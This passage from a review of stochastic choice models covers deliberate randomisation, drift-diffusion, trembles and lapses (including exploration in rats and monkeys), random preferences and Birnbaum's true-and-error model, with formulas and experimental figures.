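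The experiment also separated the stakes from the difficulty of the comparison. The longest possible line paid $20 in half of the choices and $10 in the other half. Doubling the payment doubled the difference in money between any two lines, so if people's errors were noise added to the value of money, they should have made fewer errors at the higher rate. They took longer and looked back and forth more often at the higher rate, but Duffy and Smith found no improvement in accuracy. People also made more errors when both lines were longer, even if the difference in length was the same.

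These errors therefore seem to come from judging length, and the difference in money mattered only because it came with a visible difference in length. A Boltzmann formula based on dollars would fit both payment rates only if β were half as large at the higher rate. Choosing between lotteries is a different task, and misjudging a length may not be much like misjudging how much one wants something.

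### Switching on purpose

People might also give different answers deliberately. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) argue in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* that this is the main reason for inconsistent choices in their experiment. The seven pairs that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reused came from this experiment.

Agranov and Ortoleva first showed 80 students in Los Angeles ten pairs of lotteries, three times each, with other questions in between. Later they showed the students seven of the pairs three times in a row, after telling them that the questions would be repeated. They paid each student for only one of these choices, picked at random, so nobody could build up a portfolio of safe and risky bets. When the repeats were far apart, 90% of students changed their choice on at least one pair, and 71% still did when the repeats were in a row.

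This second figure is hard to explain as ordinary noise. A student's mood or attitude to risk is unlikely to change within a few seconds, and there is little reason to evaluate the same two lotteries again. The students do not seem to have done so, since on hard pairs they took a median of seven seconds over the first presentation and two seconds over each repeat, about as long as it takes to move the mouse.

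Agranov and Ortoleva also asked students why they had switched, and two assistants independently classified the answers. The assistants agreed on how to classify the answers of 52 students who had switched between consecutive repeats. Of these students, 41 said they had switched deliberately, six said they had changed their minds, and none called it a mistake. Most of those who switched deliberately mentioned hedging or the differing riskiness of the options. In three shorter experiments with consecutive repeats, 50% of people switched between lotteries at ten times the stakes, 34% between payment schedules, and 42% between ways of dividing money among three people.

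Expected utility theory gives no reason to hedge, because a random mixture of two options is worth the average of their values, which can't exceed the value of the better one. Some other theories do. In Agranov and Ortoleva's example, a person is unsure how to value money and judges every prospect by its least favourable valuation. Suppose lottery A is worth £30 on one valuation and £50 on another, while lottery B is worth £50 on the first and £30 on the second. The person values either lottery alone at £30. An even mixture is worth nearly £40 on both valuations, so this person would rather toss a coin than choose.

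Agranov and Ortoleva also claimed that the utility gap did little to explain who switched and when. They found that switching depended instead on whether a pair was hard, meaning that neither lottery was clearly better. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reanalysed the data and disagreed. The lotteries in hard pairs differed in average payout by at most 7.25 tokens and those in easy pairs by at least 15, with none in between. Agranov and Ortoleva had used a pilot study to choose the pairs, calling a pair hard if people had split evenly and answered slowly. The label was therefore already a rough measure of the utility gap, and a regression that includes both cannot separate their effects. This objection seems right, because the 30 new pairs in the Zurich experiment, many of which fall between the two extremes, showed the gradient that the original design could not.

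### Comparing repeated choices with chosen mixtures

If people switch to create a mixture, their repeated choices should resemble the mixture they pick when offered one. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested this in the second part of the Zurich experiment. For each of the 37 pairs, students chose one of five urns, which gave them the first lottery with a probability of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Four repeated choices can produce the same five proportions.

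Students chose a mixture in 945 cases, about a quarter of the total. Their earlier choices had matched the mixture in only 144 of these, or 15.2%. In 61% of the 945 cases, the student had made the same choice all four times.

Requiring an exact match is strict, because students in the first part did not know how often a pair would come back and so could not have planned to choose a lottery in exactly two presentations out of four. In a looser version of the theory, students choose at random each time, using the probabilities in the mixture they later chose. Their choices would then have matched the mixture about 41% of the time, and all four choices would have been the same about 25% of the time. The observed figures are far from both, so this version fails too, unless students' wish to randomise changed between the two parts.

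Students chose a mixture in 51% of the cases where they had earlier given mixed answers, but in only 19% of the cases where they had been consistent. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues attribute both behaviours to near-indifference, which makes a person more likely to waver and more likely to let a draw from an urn decide.

A second experiment tested this cause. The researchers offered 225 people a free coin toss as a third option and halved every payout in half of the choices, which shrinks the utility gap without changing which lottery pays more. People tossed the coin in 5.5% of these choices, compared with 4.7% at full stakes, a statistically significant but very small increase. At full stakes, they tossed it almost as often for easy pairs (4.2%) as for hard ones (4.7%). If closeness to indifference were the main reason for tossing the coin, we would expect a larger difference.

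In the third experiment, 221 people saw the seven original pairs eight times each, four times with a coin toss available. They tossed the coin in 11.9% of cases when it was free and in 4.5% when it cost between 10p and 50p. About a quarter of the participants paid for it at least once, close to the 29% of students who paid a small fee in Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment. Nobody who maximises expected utility would knowingly pay for a coin toss, so this is some of the best evidence that some people have a taste for randomising.

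Some of these tosses may have been careless, though. People tossed the coin in 7.0% of cases for the hard pairs, but also in 5.2% of cases for the dominated pair, where both options were certain (103 or 98 points) and hedging achieves nothing. And people who tossed the coin more often were not noticeably less consistent in their ordinary choices (correlation 0.07).

When asked afterwards, 198 of the 221 said they had noticed the repeats, and 31 of these said they had not tried to be consistent. Ten of the 31 described some form of hedging. This is a much smaller share than among Agranov and Ortoleva's students, who knew in advance that each question would come three times in a row. Those students may have taken the announcement to mean that they should vary their answers. People are also poor at reporting the causes of their own behaviour, and some may have made up a reason afterwards.

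None of the three experiments used consecutive repeats, so they do not contradict Agranov and Ortoleva's most striking result, that some people randomise on purpose when they know they will immediately face the same choice again. But deliberate randomising explains little of the inconsistency in ordinary retests, where the repeats are far apart and unannounced.

### Evidence accumulation and response times

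The Boltzmann formula gives the probability of each choice but does not describe how a person arrives at it. The drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978, does. In this model, a person who compares A with B gathers many small, unreliable pieces of evidence, perhaps by recalling past experiences or imagining each outcome, and keeps a running total. In the version that Agranov and Ortoleva give, the total X starts at zero and changes at each step according to

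X(t) = X(t − 1) + α(u_A − u_B) + ε(t)

where ε is a random error with a mean of zero and a variance of one, and α measures how clearly the evidence reflects the utility gap. The person chooses A when the total reaches an upper threshold b, and B when it reaches −b. A large gap moves the total steadily towards the correct threshold. With a small gap, chance has more influence and can carry the total to the wrong one.

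If each step is small compared with the threshold, the probability of choosing A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2αb(u_A − u_B)))

This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 2αb. The rationality parameter β has a psychological meaning, since it rises with the clarity of the evidence (α) and the amount of evidence a person demands before choosing (b).

The model also predicts that the average time taken to choose falls as the gap grows, in proportion to tanh(x)/x, where x is half of β times the gap.

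| β × utility gap | Picks the better option | Average decision time, relative to no gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 73% | 92% |
| 2 | 88% | 76% |
| 4 | 98% | 48% |

A more cautious person, who waits for twice as much evidence, has twice the β but takes four times as long to choose between options of equal value.

Response times fit the general pattern, with people taking longer over harder choices. Agranov and Ortoleva's students took 14.3 seconds on average over hard pairs when they first saw them and 4.8 seconds over easy ones, though the researchers had selected the pairs partly for this difference. In an experiment in Duffy and Smith's (2025) *An economist and a psychologist form a line*, participants looked for the longest of several lines. They found it 96% of the time in easy sets, 75% in medium ones and 39% in difficult ones, and took 10.0, 13.8 and 16.1 seconds respectively.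 Because researchers can measure response time separately from the choice itself, they can use it as a second sign of how strong a preference is.

The simplest version of the model wrongly predicts that, for a given gap, mistakes take as long as correct choices. In the experiment with pairs of lines, Duffy and Smith found that mistakes took longer, even after allowing for the difference in length, although this effect weakened during the session. Participants in the kidney study also took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. Drew Fudenberg, Philipp Strack and Tomasz Strzalecki later explained this with a model in which people do not know at first how far apart the options are. Someone who is still undecided after a long time has reason to think the options are close, and settles for weaker evidence.

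The model's prediction for consecutive repeats of a question depends on an extra assumption about whether people gather new evidence each time. Agranov and Ortoleva assume that people do not, in which case they should never switch answers. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues reply that the brain may sample afresh every time. That would produce switching, but it does not fit well with answers that took two seconds.

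### The shape of the curve

The logistic curve in the Boltzmann formula is only one of many curves compatible with a falling error rate. The rank correlation of 0.71 would be the same for any of them, because it uses only the order of the pairs. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assumed normally distributed errors, as in Thurstone's model, when they estimated their students' utilities.

A similar gradient can also arise without any noise in utility. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, propose that people take in numbers imprecisely, including sums of money. In their model, the mental impression of a number n varies around log n with a constant standard deviation ν. The probability of judging n₂ to be larger than n₁ is then

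Φ(log(n₂/n₁) / (√2 × ν))

The difficulty of comparing two groups of dots depends on the ratio of their numbers, so telling 40 dots from 44 is as hard as telling 400 from 440. A Boltzmann formula with utility proportional to the number of dots would make the log-odds of a correct answer ten times greater for the larger pair. Comparisons of line length show a similar pattern. People made more errors with longer lines, and Duffy and Smith fit people's choices better with the logarithm of length than with length itself.

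Duffy and Smith also compared logistic and normal curves using the Akaike information criterion, which is lower for models that fit closely with fewer parameters. When they assumed that everyone was equally accurate, the logistic curve fit clearly better, scoring 14,169 against 14,221 for the normal curve. In their best-fitting version, which used the logarithm of length and let accuracy and left-right bias vary by person, the two fit about equally well, with scores of 12,749 for the logistic curve and 12,748 for the normal curve.

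The early advantage may therefore have come from pooling different people. If everyone follows a normal curve but some people are more accurate than others, their average curve has more errors at large differences than a normal curve fitted to it, so it looks more like a logistic curve. Duffy and Smith's method picked the right curve at least 92% of the time on simulated data, but their simulated people were all identical.

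The logistic and normal curves differ most where errors are rare. Suppose both predict errors in 25% of choices at some utility gap. At three times that gap, the logistic curve predicts errors in 3.6% of choices and the normal curve in 2.2%. At four times the gap, the figures are 1.2% and 0.3%. Measuring such small rates takes thousands of choices between options far apart in utility, and a few careless clicks would hide the difference.

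## Lapses unrelated to how good the options are

People make a few mistakes even when the right answer is obvious, perhaps because they misread a question or stop paying attention. These lapses, also called trembles, are too rare in lottery experiments to explain most reversals, but a model that leaves them out can badly misjudge how strongly a person's choices depend on utility.

### The pure tremble model

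In the pure tremble model, lapses are the only source of noise. The person has fixed preferences, follows them with probability 1 − ω, and chooses at random with probability ω, whatever the options are. With two options, a random choice picks the worse one half the time, so the person's overall probability of choosing it is ω/2.

Camerer and Harless (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, used a model of this kind to compare theories of choice under risk on 23 data sets. Earlier researchers had usually counted the answers that fitted each theory and ignored any pattern in the rest. Assuming a constant error rate allows those patterns to be used as evidence when comparing the theories.

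Economists call the following pair of questions a common ratio problem. The first offers £30 for certain or an 80% chance of £40. The second divides both chances of winning by four, offering a 25% chance of £30 or a 20% chance of £40. According to expected utility theory, anyone who prefers the £30 option in the first question must also prefer it in the second. If people make mistakes with a constant probability e, they will switch from £30 to £40 with probability e(1 − e), and from £40 to £30 with the same probability, because either switch takes one correct answer and one mistake. This holds however many people prefer each option. If far more people switch in one direction than in the other, a researcher who assumes constant trembles must reject expected utility theory.

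With graded noise, by contrast, dividing the chances by four makes the second question harder, because it also divides the utility gap by four. A Boltzmann chooser who makes mistakes 5% of the time on the first question will make them 32% of the time on the second. If 80% of people prefer the £30 option and the rest prefer the £40 option just as strongly, about 25% will switch from £30 to £40 and only 9% from £40 to £30. They all have preferences that fit expected utility theory, so the choice of noise model can determine which theory of preferences appears to be right.

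Ballinger and Wilcox (1997), in *Decisions, Error and Heterogeneity*, used common ratio data to test six restrictions on choice probabilities, and the data supported only two. They rejected a constant error rate. They also rejected every restriction they tested on how people may differ from one another, which is a problem for any model that gives everyone the same error rate.

### Different people, different errors

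In *Which Error Story is Best?*, Carbone and Hey (1999) compared pure trembles with the Fechner model separately for each person in Hey and Orme's data, which cover 80 people on two occasions. These people's true preferences are unknown, so Carbone and Hey combined each noise model with nine theories of preference, from maximising the average payout to several generalisations of expected utility.

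Under pure trembles, every mistake counts equally, so the best-fitting preferences are those that mispredict the fewest choices. The Fechner model instead penalises a choice against a strong preference much more heavily than a choice against a weak one.

Pure trembles generally fitted better after a correction for the number of parameters in each theory, but the results varied greatly between people. For three of the first four participants on the first occasion, tremble models took at least eight of the nine top places, whatever the theory of preference. For the other participant, Fechner models took eight of them. Many more people showed a clear pattern one way or the other than would be expected by chance. Carbone and Hey concluded that looking for one best noise model for everyone would be "seriously misleading".

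These differences may not be lasting traits. Among the models in which people maximise the average payout, the Fechner version fitted better for 28 people on the first occasion and for 40 on the second, so the better-fitting model changed for at least 12 people.

The comparison also favors the tremble model. Participants could say that they were indifferent, so each question had three possible answers. The Fechner model had to predict which of the three a person gave, but the tremble model treated any wrong answer as a mistake. Carbone and Hey also tested each kind of noise separately, so a person whose choices contain both could be classified under either model.

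### Combining trembles with graded noise

A mixture of the two models allows for both kinds of error:

P(A over B) = (1 − ω) × F(u_A − u_B) + ω/2

F is the graded-noise curve, such as the logistic curve in the Boltzmann formula. The person follows this curve with probability 1 − ω and otherwise chooses at random. Setting ω to zero leaves only graded noise. If F instead jumps from 0 to 1 when A becomes the better option, the formula gives the pure tremble model.

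The table shows how often a person picks the worse option under each model, using a logistic curve for the graded noise.

| β × utility gap | Graded noise only | Graded noise and 4% trembles | 20% trembles only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.8% | 10% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 10% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 3.7% | 10% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 2.2% | 10% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 2.0% | 10% |

Trembles hardly matter when the options are close, because the person makes many graded errors anyway. When the options are far apart, graded errors almost disappear but the trembles remain, so the error rate never falls below ω/2. Under the Boltzmann formula alone, the log-odds of choosing the better option grow without limit as the gap widens, but with 4% trembles they never exceed 3.9, which corresponds to a 98% chance.

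Easy questions are therefore best for measuring trembles. The clearest cases are questions with a dominated option, one that is worse than another option in some respect and better in none.

### Thirteen dominated choices

Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, analysed an experiment in which 92 students made 45 choices between lotteries, each twice. Five of the 45 choices included a dominated option, which gave the students 920 chances to choose one, and they did so 13 times. When neither option dominated the other, they reversed their choice 18.3% of the time.

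If trembles caused all these reversals, the formula for turning a reversal rate into a choice probability gives

p = (1 + √(1 − 2 × 0.183)) / 2 = 0.898

The students would then have made a mistake on 10.2% of choices, so ω would be about 20%. They would have chosen a dominated option about 94 times, but they did so 13 times. That is a mistake rate of 1.4%, which makes ω about 3%. Trembles this rare would produce a reversal rate of only 2.8%.

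Giving each student a different tremble rate widens the gap. For a given average tremble rate, a group with varied rates has fewer reversals than a group with a single shared rate, because 2p(1 − p) levels off as p approaches one half. The average ω would therefore have to be even higher than 20% to produce the same reversals. Assuming that people tremble less when an option is dominated would mean that trembles are no longer independent of the options. Most of the reversals must therefore have another cause.

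Yet trembles greatly improved the fit of the models. Loomes and colleagues added them to a Fechner model based on rank-dependent utility, a generalisation of expected utility theory in which people distort probabilities according to how each outcome ranks among the others. The likelihood-ratio statistics were 167 and 232 for the two groups of students, and a value of about 4 is normally enough to justify one extra parameter. A value of 167 means that that group's choices were about 10³⁶ times more probable under the best-fitting model with trembles than under the best one without them.

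The two results are compatible. A graded-noise curve makes errors at large utility gaps extremely improbable, so even a few of them greatly worsen its fit. Trembles account for those errors, so the curve can be fitted to the harder questions.

The best model overall combined trembles with random preferences. A single dominated choice would refute a random preference model that had no trembles. Adding trembles can explain these rare mistakes on obvious questions, while varying preferences can explain the many reversals on ordinary ones.

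Even the tremble rate varied. In one group, the estimated rate fell from 11% to 1% over the 90 choices, so mistakes of this kind went from about one choice in 18 to one in 200. The students may have needed time to get used to the task or to the way it displayed the lotteries. Spicer and colleagues' participants also became more consistent as their session went on, perhaps partly because they lapsed less.

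Other experiments with people have found similarly low rates on easy questions. If the four Zurich students who wavered between 103 and 98 points each slipped once, ω was about 2% in that experiment. Participants' stability on the uncontroversial kidney scenarios also implies an ω of at most 2%.

### How one blink flattens the curve

Perception researchers have dealt with lapses for a long time, because they often fit a curve to the answers of one observer who judges hundreds of stimuli. This curve, the psychometric function, shows how the proportion of correct answers rises as the stimulus gets stronger. Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, write it as

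ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) × F(x)

Here x is the strength of the stimulus and F rises from 0 to 1. If the observer must choose between two answers, γ is 0.5, the success rate from guessing alone. The lapse parameter λ is the error rate that remains however strong the stimulus is, so it equals ω/2 in the tremble model. Researchers commonly set λ to zero.

Wichmann and Hill describe an observer who is trying to detect a faint visual stimulus at six strengths, with 50 trials at each. The observer has one trial left, at the greatest strength, and has answered the other 49 at that strength correctly. The curve fitted so far has a slope of 1.045. On the final trial the observer blinks, misses the stimulus and guesses wrongly. If the lapse rate λ is fixed at zero, this one error lowers the fitted slope to 0.560, which makes the observer seem about half as sensitive to changes in the stimulus.

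This happens because researchers normally choose the curve that makes all the answers together most probable. Under the original curve, the chance of a wrong answer at the greatest strength was about three in a quadrillion, so no fit could keep that curve after such an answer. With its upper limit fixed at 100%, the curve can allow for the error only by becoming shallower, even though it then fits the other answers worse. When Wichmann and Hill let λ vary, they estimated it at 0.014 and the slope at 1.062, almost the same slope as before the blink. They restricted λ to between 0 and 0.06, on the grounds that an observer who lapses more often needs encouragement or replacement.

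Unmodelled lapses lower the estimate of β in the same way, so a person seems less rational than they are. Suppose someone with a β of 1 trembles on 4% of occasions and faces utility gaps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 equally often. A researcher who knows the gaps and fits a Boltzmann formula without trembles to a very large number of these choices will estimate β at about 0.77. The fitted formula then underestimates how well the person chooses between close options. At a gap of 1, it predicts that they will pick the better option 68% of the time, but they do so 72% of the time. A machine that infers rewards from choices can make the same mistake.

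### Lapses as exploration

Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, found that the lapse rate in rats depends on both the question and the reward. If lapses were just slips, it should depend on neither. The 17 rats heard clicks, saw flashes, or got both at the same rate. They earned a drop of water for moving right if the rate was above 12.5 per second and left if it was below.

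The rats lapsed on 21% of trials with clicks alone and 17% with flashes alone, but only 6% with both. A fixed rate of slips in movement cannot explain this, because the rats made the same movements in all three conditions. Most individual rats' choices were also inconsistent with the assumption that lapses stay below 10%, so limits that suit practised human observers can be too strict for other animals.

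When the analysis left out lapses, the rats seemed to combine sight and sound better than the theoretical optimum, which researchers calculate from performance with each sense alone. Lapses were most common in the single-sense trials, so ignoring them flattened the fitted curves for those trials the most and made the calculated optimum too low. Once Pisupati and colleagues let the lapse rate differ between conditions, the rats' performance matched the optimum.

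Inattention might still explain the different rates, since clicks and flashes together are harder to miss. To test this, the researchers added trials in which the flashes always came at 12 per second, so close to the boundary that they gave the rat almost no help. These trials were as noticeable as the ordinary ones with both signals, and a rat could not tell the two kinds apart without paying attention. If inattention caused the lapses, they should have been equally common in both, but the rats lapsed more when the flashes were uninformative.

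Pisupati and colleagues propose that the rats were exploring. An animal that is unsure how well each response pays can learn something by occasionally trying the one that seems worse. They model this with a Boltzmann rule applied to the expected reward from each response. Even when the rat is certain of the right answer, the difference in expected reward cannot exceed the value of the water, r. The error rate therefore cannot fall below

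1 / (1 + exp(βr))

If lapses are equally common on both sides, a lapse rate of 6% corresponds to a βr of about 3.5, and a lapse rate of 21% to about 2.1. These lapses are graded noise in the value of the reward, but on a graph of errors against click rate they look exactly like trembles, because making the click rate easier to judge does not remove them.

The exploration model also predicts that changing the reward on one side will change only the lapses towards that side. The researchers found this when they changed either the size or the probability of the reward. This is strong evidence against explaining lapses as slips unrelated to value.

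Evidence from monkeys supports the same conclusion. *Tonic exploration governs both flexibility and lapses* (2019) reports that monkeys tended to learn more in sessions when they lapsed more. The researchers measured learning by how much the reward on one trial affected the next decision. Across 89 baseline sessions, this measure rose with the lapse rate (correlation 0.49). If fatigue or boredom caused the lapses, the monkeys should have learned least in the sessions when they lapsed most.

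Exploration is a less plausible explanation for lapses in most lottery experiments. Hey and Orme's participants, for example, knew the odds, and the experimenters played out only one randomly selected question, after participants had answered all 100, so choosing the worse lottery would have taught participants nothing about how to answer the next question.

### Lapses that come in runs

Lapses may also come from spells of disengagement, in which an animal pays little attention to the stimulus for many trials in a row. Researchers look for these spells with a hidden Markov model, which treats the animal as switching between hidden states. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* (2025) explains that each state has its own decision rule, with weights for the stimulus and for other influences such as recent choices and rewards.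 Fitting the model gives estimates of these rules and of the chance of switching between states.

*Temporal regularities shape perceptual decisions and striatal dopamine signals* (2024) applied a two-state version of the model to mice. The stimulus influenced their choices strongly in one state and weakly in the other. This is only weak evidence for distinct states, because a two-state model always produces two states, and the stimulus will nearly always have more weight in one of them. In *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* (2024), mice switched between several states of performance, and these switches were predicted by their arousal and spontaneous movements, which researchers can measure separately. The experiment used a running wheel to raise arousal and long pauses between trials to let it fall, so the mice ranged from drowsy to highly aroused.

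Over a whole session, disengagement can produce the same average error rate as a constant tremble. A mouse that never errs on easy trials while engaged, but guesses on 10% of trials, gets 5% of easy trials wrong, as does a mouse with an ω of 10%. The order of the errors distinguishes the two. If trembles are independent, the chance of an error on an easy trial is still 5% after an error on the previous one. If the mouse instead has a 95% chance of staying disengaged from one trial to the next, an error on an easy trial shows that it is disengaged, so if the next trial is also easy, the chance of another error is 47.5%.

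Runs of lapses would violate the Boltzmann model's assumption that repeated choices are independent draws. Wilcox could not reject independence in people's choices between two options, which is some evidence against long spells of guessing. But lapses in human lottery experiments are so rare that short spells would be hard to detect. Loomes and colleagues observed 13 dominated choices among 92 students, too few to show whether lapses came in runs.

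## Whether preferences themselves vary from one occasion to the next

Someone who answers the same question differently on two occasions may have followed their preferences exactly both times, if those preferences changed in between. Random preference models explain inconsistency this way. Some evidence suggests that people's preferences shift during an experiment and between sessions a few days apart, but researchers cannot distinguish such shifts from ordinary noise in most repeated-choice data.

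### One person with varying caution

Economists often summarise a person's attitude to risk in a single number, ω, and give a sum of money m the utility

u(m) = m^(1−ω) / (1−ω)

or log m if ω is exactly 1. The utility of a gamble is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Someone with an ω of zero cares only about the average payout, and a higher ω means more caution. A person choosing between £40 for certain and an even chance of £100 is indifferent if ω is about 0.24.

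Suppose a person draws a new ω uniformly between 0 and 1 before each choice. They take the gamble whenever ω is below 0.24, so they take it 24% of the time and have a reversal rate of about 37%, although they never make a mistake. A person with a fixed ω and noisy utilities could produce the same rates for this pair, but the two models' other predictions differ.

One difference concerns dominated options. Compare an even chance of £100 or £20 with an even chance of £90 or £10. The first gamble's advantage is

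½[u(100) − u(90)] + ½[u(20) − u(10)]

Both brackets are positive for every ω, so no draw makes the second gamble better, and the person never chooses it. With a Gumbel or normal error added to each utility instead, there is always some chance that the person chooses the second gamble.

The models also differ in how consistent they predict related choices will be. Suppose the same person is also offered £40 or an even chance of £120, and takes the gamble if ω is below 0.37. If one draw of ω determines both choices, they will never take the £100 gamble and refuse the £120 one. If they draw a new ω for each question, they will choose this combination about 15% of the time. Independent errors added to fixed utilities can also produce it. The prediction from varying ω therefore depends on how long each draw lasts, which could be a few seconds or a whole day.

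### How added noise can reverse the effect of caution

Adding noise to utility can produce odd predictions about how risk aversion affects choice. In *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) consider a choice between $5 for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $60 and a 90% chance of $1. People whose risk aversion, ω, is below about 0.19 prefer the gamble, and more cautious people prefer the $5. The probability of gambling should therefore fall steadily as ω rises. In the Boltzmann model with a β of 1, it falls only until ω reaches 0.75, and then it rises.

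The table compares this with a model in which ω itself varies from choice to choice, following a logistic distribution centered on the person's typical value with a scale of 0.5.

| Typical ω | Chance of gambling, noise added to utility | Chance of gambling, ω varies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 35% |
| 0.75 | 22% | 24% |
| 1 | 23% | 16% |
| 2 | 33% | 3% |
| 3 | 39% | 0.4% |

The reversal happens because the Boltzmann formula depends only on the difference in utility. As ω grows, the utility of every payment of $1 or more approaches zero, so the difference between the utilities of the $5 and the gamble does too. With an ω of 3, the $5 has a utility of −0.02 and the gamble has a utility of −0.45. As the difference shrinks, the predicted probability of choosing the gamble approaches 50%. That probability is below 50% for everyone who prefers the $5, so it must rise at some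 point.

Apesteguia and Ballester proved that this happens for every pair of gambles in which more cautious people favour one option, unless one option dominates the other. It also happens with normal errors and with another common utility function. The same underlying problem makes β hard to compare between people, because giving a bold person and a cautious person the same β assumes that a unit of utility means the same thing on their different utility curves.

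This makes ω hard to estimate from choices. With β at 1, a person who gambles 23% of the time could have an ω of either 0.57 or 1. No value of ω predicts a gambling rate below 22%, so the best estimate for someone who never gambles is 0.75, however cautious they are. Multiplying all the payments makes the problem worse, because the turning point falls towards 0.19, the value at which people are indifferent.

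The problem also affects gambles used in real experiments. Apesteguia and Ballester calculated the turning points for 36 pairs of gambles from an earlier experiment with 253 people, and the turning points ranged from −1.7 to 2.3. The estimated ω for the whole group was 0.66 with noise added to utility and 0.75 with a varying ω. The first estimate is above the turning point for 22 of the 36 pairs. For the most cautious people, the estimates were further apart, at 1.46 with noise added to utility and 1.87 with a varying ω. Nobody knows these people's true ω, but the estimates differ in the direction the theory predicts.

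Apesteguia and Ballester therefore recommend putting the noise on ω, in what they call a random parameter model. If ω* is the value at which a person would be indifferent, the probability of choosing the riskier gamble is

P(riskier) = Ψ(ω* − ω)

where Ψ is the cumulative distribution of the error in ω. This always falls as ω rises. The same remedy works for patience, where noise added to utility can make a less patient person seem more willing to wait. In the experiment's data on delayed payments, however, the two methods gave almost identical estimates.

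The recommendation rests on mathematical consistency, not on evidence that anyone's caution changes between choices. An analyst could instead keep ω fixed and rescale the utilities, as Nathaniel Wilcox proposed, although Apesteguia and Ballester show that his rescaling doesn't solve the problem for gambles with more than three possible outcomes. Loomes and colleagues found that random preferences with trembles fitted their data best, which is more direct evidence that preferences vary.

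### Transitive preferences that look like a cycle

Varying preferences can produce choice proportions that no fixed set of utilities could. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes an adviser who meets a student three times a week at the alumni center (A), the library (B) or the coffee shop (C). Each time, the student offers two of the three places and the adviser picks the one closer to where she taught that day. She chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time.

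Suppose an adviser ranks three options ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays. Her preferences are transitive every day, meaning that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Over the three days, however, she prefers A to B twice, B to C twice, and C to A twice. With fixed utilities and Boltzmann noise, these proportions would require A to be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

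Varying preferences still cannot explain every set of proportions. If each ranking is transitive, the proportions must satisfy what mathematicians call a triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Another adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90%, and A over C 70%, so the total is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1. If each choice follows his ranking on that occasion, he ranks B above A on 10% of occasions and C above B on 10%. He must then rank A first, B second and C third on at least 80% of occasions, so he should choose A over C at least 80% of the time.

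In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that some people's preferences between gambles form cycles. He had selected eight of 18 volunteers because they seemed to show this pattern, and each of the eight chose 20 times between the gambles in each of the ten pairs that five gambles can form. Regenwetter and colleagues found that six of the eight violated at least one triangle inequality, but the violation was statistically significant for only one person. They then ran a similar experiment with 18 unselected students and three sets of gambles. Two of the 54 resulting tests showed a significant violation, both for the same student.

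This is good evidence against widespread cycles, but it doesn't favour varying preferences over added noise. The Luce rule and Thurstone's model also satisfy the triangle inequalities, since adding a random error to every utility amounts to drawing a random ranking of the options.

### The true-and-error model

Regenwetter and colleagues used a statistical test that assumes a person's answers are independent draws with constant probabilities. To make this assumption more plausible, they put other gambles between repeats of the same pair. Birnbaum argued in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (2011) that these precautions do not guarantee independence, and that choice proportions can be misleading when answers are not independent.

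In one of his hypothetical examples, a person makes all three pairwise choices among A, B and C in each of 100 blocks of questions. In 66 blocks they choose A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 34 they make the opposite choices. Their preferences form a cycle in every block. But overall they choose A over B 66% of the time, B over C 66% of the time and A over C 34% of the time. These proportions satisfy the triangle inequality and are almost the same as the first adviser's. To distinguish this person from the adviser, a researcher has to look at which answers occur together.

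Birnbaum also checked independence in the data from Regenwetter and colleagues' 18 students. Each student had answered every pair 20 times, which allows 190 comparisons between repetitions. If the answers were independent draws with constant probabilities, nearby repetitions should agree no more than distant ones. For 15 of the 18 students, agreement fell as the repetitions got further apart. If rises and falls were equally likely, 15 or more falls would occur about 0.4% of the time. The median correlation between agreement and distance was −0.58, though this doesn't measure how much agreement fell.

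Birnbaum suggested slow drift as an explanation, and described a person whose weighting of probabilities gradually changes. Of the students' five gambles, this person at first prefers a 46% chance of $22.40 to a 29% chance of $28, but by the end prefers the 29% chance of $28. Changing a single parameter from 0.7 to 0.4 is enough to reverse their ranking of all five. In another experiment, a few people's answers fitted one ranking perfectly for at least two blocks of 20 choices, and later fitted the opposite ranking just as perfectly. This would be extremely unlikely if they drew a new ranking for every question.

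Birnbaum's alternative is the true-and-error model. Within a block of questions, a person has one fixed set of true preferences but makes independent errors in reporting them. The true preferences may change between blocks. Suppose the person truly prefers a safe gamble S to a risky one with probability p, and makes an error on this question with probability e. If the question appears twice in a block, then

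P(S both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

P(switch) = 2e(1 − e)

The person switches only if exactly one of the two answers is an error, so p drops out of the second equation. Researchers can therefore estimate the error rate from reversals within a block, even if the person's true preference varies from block to block.

Birnbaum attributes these errors to a "trembling brain", since people can misread, misjudge or misremember a gamble as well as press the wrong button. e can differ from question to question, unlike the constant tremble in the previous section.

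Birnbaum fitted the model to data from 327 people who had each answered ten questions twice. On one question, 186 people chose the safer gamble both times, 77 chose the riskier one both times, and 64 switched. If every answer had been an independent draw with the group's overall proportions, about 145 people would have switched. With an error rate of 11%, the model predicts 64 switches, and it fitted the other nine questions well too. But this comparison pools answers from different people. As Birnbaum acknowledges, pooled answers will always look dependent when people consistently disagree with one another, so the result is not evidence that anyone's preferences drifted.

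The estimated error rates fit the idea of graded noise. The gambles formed a series in which the prize rose as the chance of winning fell. Error rates averaged 12% for the four pairs of neighbouring gambles and 7% for the six pairs that were further apart.

### The dispute over independence

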